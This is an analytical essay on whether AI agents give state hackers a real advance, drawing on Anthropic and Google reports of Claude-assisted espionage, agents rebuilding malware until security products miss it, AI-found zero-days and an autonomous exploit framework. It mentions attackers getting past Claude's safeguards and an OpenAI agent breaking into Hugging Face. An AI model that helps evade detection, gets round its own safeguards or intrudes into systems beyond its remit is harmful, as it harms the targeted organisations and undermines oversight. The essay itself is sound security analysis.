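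Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Card called the report a marketing stunt, and Jones (2025) argued in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* that such disclosures help the company promote itself. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. The Stack recalled that Anthropic's security chief had retreated from a 2024 claim about a model's ability to find software flaws after a researcher showed that the model had apparently invented both a flaw and its fix.

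Anthropic had interests at stake. Graham used the campaign to argue for keeping restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, which would also hold back the company's Chinese competitors. But if LeCun were right, one would expect a call for limits on open models, and neither the report nor Graham's testimony included one. Meta, which had released open models, also had an interest in the matter. Anthropic also disclosed facts that made it look bad, including that attackers had got around its safeguards, and Graham testified under oath. Anthropic's motives are a good reason to want independent evidence, but they don't show that its account is false.

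Some observers wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted Anthropic to notice them, as a message to Washington. That theory is hard to reconcile with the group's efforts to hide its origin and evade detection. Google and OpenAI had already caught Chinese state hackers using their models, so the choice of Claude was not especially strange. Graham said the hackers used American models because they were the best available.

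### What the case shows about the four claims

If Anthropic's basic account is right, the campaign is good evidence of an efficiency gain. Even Mitrokotsa, who found the 90 percent figure hard to believe, accepted that AI can speed up repetitive work. It remains unclear how much more effort Claude saved than ordinary automation would have.

The case provides little evidence of a new capability. Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic compared Claude's work to that of about ten people and described the group as well-resourced, so the group could probably have found ten people. The campaign also falls short of the Just Security threshold, because Claude did not run it from start to finish.

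It's unclear whether the group gained an advantage over defenders. Anthropic stopped the campaign by monitoring the use of its own model, which it could not have done if the group had used an open-weight model. Anthropic did not say whether any victims had noticed the intruders on their own. It also found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams, so banning the accounts may not have ended every intrusion.

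Anthropic argued that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The GTG-1002 campaign doesn't show that by itself, since the group was well-resourced and needed skilled people to build its framework. But less skilled attackers can copy a framework once someone has built it, and by September 2026 Anthropic had seen the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated.

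## The case that AI gives state hackers a real advance

The evidence for a real advance comes mostly from 2026, when many more groups were running agents as GTG-1002 had. Anthropic writes that shortages of working exploits and of people skilled enough to use them have historically limited hacking operations. Even a large intelligence service has to decide which targets justify using its best operators and its few zero-days. If AI can supply more of both, the service can go after targets it used to pass over. The extra labour then gives it a new capability, because a shortage of labour had protected those targets.

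### A Russian operation that rebuilt its own tools

The clearest case involving a state is GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic links to Russia's Midnight Blizzard through public reporting. It targeted more than 20 organisations, including those it only scouted or planned to attack. Most were ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

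The group copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and exported mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the design, the suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi, which let it reach travelling guests, especially people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had described the hotel method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, so that part of the account doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

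Claude worked at every stage, from finding targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People made each targeting decision and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows.

The group also used agents to keep its malware hidden. The agents checked whether security products recognised the malware and, when one did, altered and rebuilt it until none did. Each new detection used to slow attackers down, because replacing a tool took skilled programmers. Anthropic argues that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it says only that attackers can outrun detection "at least in theory".

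A simple model shows how much the faster rebuilding could matter. Suppose a set of tools works for *L* days before defenders recognise it, and the group then needs *R* days to build a replacement. The group has working tools for *L*/(*L* + *R*) of the time. If tools last ten days and agents cut rebuilding from 20 days to one, the share changes as follows:

- without agents: 10/(10 + 20) = 33 percent
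- with agents: 10/(10 + 1) = 91 percent

A team with a single set of tools would gain almost three times as much working time. A rich service could get the same result by paying enough programmers to always have the next set ready. The loop therefore probably speeds up routine work for a group that works for Russia's foreign intelligence service, but it would be closer to a new capability for a state with a handful of programmers.

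Either way, the case is evidence that AI labour can help hackers stay hidden. But the agents could respond only to alarms they could see, so they would have learned nothing from a defender who noticed strange behaviour and quietly watched. They also ran on Claude, which is how Anthropic was able to see the operation.

### The search for unknown flaws

Evidence from 2026 comes close to showing that AI has found zero-days that a group's own people could not, but the best-documented example from a state group involves flaws that were already public.

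In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test code for exploiting them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". That comes close to a new capability, but Google didn't estimate how many people the work would have taken without AI or whether North Korea could have assigned them.

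Chinese groups used AI to look for new flaws. One, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and had it examine the software of routers and similar devices. Another suspected Chinese group used AI agents to find and confirm weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google, which described both efforts, did not report that either group produced a working zero-day.

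The first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI belonged to criminals, who planned to use it in a mass attack. Google may have prevented the attack by alerting the vendor. The flaw let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, because the code had a textbook layout, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

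The type of flaw also matters: a developer had written an exception into the program that contradicted its own login check. Google says conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, while leading models can compare what code does with what its author seems to have intended. If that is right, models can do work that older automation couldn't. Critics of the Claude Code report had argued that ordinary scripts would have served the attackers about as well, but that objection is weaker here.

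Anthropic's best evidence of a new capability is GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group from Changsha that included two undergraduates. Its AI agents searched products for flaws around the clock, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies of the products. They concentrated on a major security product used to detect intruders, and found several previously unknown flaws that the group confirmed in its lab. A separate workflow identified more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices in one month.

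Ablon and Bogart estimated in 2017 that developing an exploit takes three weeks. At that rate, one specialist would need about 36 weeks to turn 12 flaws into working attacks. This comparison is rough, because some of the 12 were probably false leads and the estimate excludes the time needed to find the flaws. Still, a few students could hardly have hired that much expert labour.

It's less clear that a state gained anything. The group collected intelligence and scouted foreign governments, and its roughly 50 targets included government agencies in several regions. But it carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence team. Its members might have been contractors, or freelancers hoping to sell what they found. Anthropic saw them try to exploit government devices around the world, but it doesn't say that a newly found flaw got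 them into any.

### Attacks without a person in the loop

In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Two months later it reported one, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. The system, exploit_agent, was found on an exposed server, connected to several AI models. It watched for security updates to popular web applications, worked out which flaws the updates fixed, wrote exploits and launched them.

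Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an intrusion with no human involved at any stage, but the words he quotes from Google cover only "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The server also held stolen data and separate scripts for guessing passwords and exploring networks, so some of the data may have come from break-ins that exploit_agent didn't carry out. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, according to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. The phrase "era of autonomous attacks" comes from Google's announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes the company's AI defence product.

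Google did not link exploit_agent to any group or state. Notes in its files were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which are not typical espionage targets. The system attacked flaws that vendors had already fixed, so a ministry that installed updates immediately would have been safe from exploit_agent, although it would have had less time to install them than before.

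State groups in the same report were at an earlier stage. Google found evidence that one China-linked group was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Suspected Chinese espionage groups were also experimenting with open-source agents made for security testers.

Some evidence comes from outside the AI companies. The monitoring firm GreyNoise studied a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations through flaws in print-management software from the Australian company PaperCut. The campaign began four days after the flaws became public, and the attackers probably used language models to build their exploits. Riley reports that they gained full administrative control of one network within minutes. In November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of the open-source agents against government,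 defence and other organisations since at least August. Press accounts of these two findings name no state, so the China-linked espionage campaign that Hunt's researchers found is more relevant to state hackers.

Controlled tests such as the one by Sperisen and colleagues support the claim that agents have become capable. But a test challenge has a known solution, and the agent doesn't have to stay hidden for months or decide which stolen messages a minister would want to read. Real networks are harder. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face, apparently without aiming at particular targets, as Otto notes. That incident shows that an agent can get into a real company's systems, but it provides little evidence about sustained spying.

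The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases also didn't have its best models. They used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, which it says have safeguards that greatly limit harmful hacking. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed. The cases therefore probably understate what a state could do if it had access to the strongest models.

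### The rise in zero-days

Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Otto. This rise seems at first to show AI's effect directly. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) reported a total of 90 for 2025, down from a record of 100.

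August's total was probably more than an ordinary fluctuation. If zero-days appeared independently at an average rate of 11 a month, the chance of 22 or more in a particular month would be about 1 in 440 under the Poisson distribution (the standard formula for such counts). The chance of at least one such month in eight would be about 2 percent. But zero-days don't appear independently. The attackers who first exploited PaperCut's software in late August chained two zero-days, so a single attack could add two to the month's total.

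An increase in recorded zero-days could also have causes other than hackers' use of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if someone exploited it before a fix was public, and it warns that its figures may not include every case. Better detection would therefore raise the count even if attackers did nothing new. Google also noted in its review of 2025's zero-days that China-linked spies had become faster that year at developing exploits and sharing them between groups.

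More people were looking for flaws as well. Monthly disclosures of software flaws of all kinds rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). AI explains part of this rise, but submissions to the main US database had already grown by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025.

AI used by defenders can also lead to attacks. Greig describes a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software that a security company's AI agent found on its own. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public announcement, and five more were within a week.

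In its September analysis, Google attributed the year's growth in exploitation to rapid attacks on high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Google suggested that attackers may find it easier to have models study published fixes, as exploit_agent did, than to search for unknown flaws. The monthly total for August doesn't show who exploited each flaw or how they found it, so it isn't enough to credit AI with the figure or to conclude that state hackers benefited.

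### Familiar methods and noisy agents

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Matthews that attackers mostly still pursue "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Anthropic agrees that none of its cases depended on a technique new to defenders. This evidence nearly rules out a real advance if one requires "previously impossible outputs", as the sceptic in Lawfare proposed.

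It does much less to settle whether a group can now do something it couldn't do with its own resources. The Changsha group searched for flaws using methods that any specialist would recognise, but it found new ones.

Detection is a more serious problem for spies than for thieves. Google found that current agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and traces in code that make intrusions easier to catch, Markovic reports. A thief may not care about being detected after the theft. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a case in which a financially motivated attacker could have had what it wanted before anyone responded. The fisheries team wants a year of mail, so its operation fails if the ministry discovers the intrusion on the second day.

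GTG-20006 suggests that agents don't have to be noisy, because skilled people had its agents work on avoiding detection. Google also expects the frameworks to become stealthier. For now, though, the publicly known operations with the least human involvement tend to be criminal or activist, and people stayed in charge of targeting in the clearest state operation.

More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more damage. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it saw. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that AI had probably written many of them, and that most didn't work.

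### Whether weaker attackers gain more

Anthropic's most striking example of levelling is a single French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and news media, and broke into at least 14. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, and the exploit worked against at least four websites. Google also warned about levelling in September, as Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

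The activist had about as many victims as the Russian operation, but this doesn't show that the two were equally capable, because a political party is usually much easier to break into than a defence ministry. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age for *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that well-resourced states keep an "edge" in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets. He thought AI helped smaller criminal groups by lowering the cost of work that used to need a specialist.

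AI can give a weaker state a real advance even if it narrows a stronger state's lead. If students in Changsha can find unknown flaws in a major security product, a government with no experienced specialists could hire a few such students and try the same.

The largest intelligence services could already find such flaws, but their secret stocks of zero-days may lose value as others find the same ones. Disclosures doubled in eight months, so researchers and software makers have probably exposed some flaws that an intelligence service was saving.
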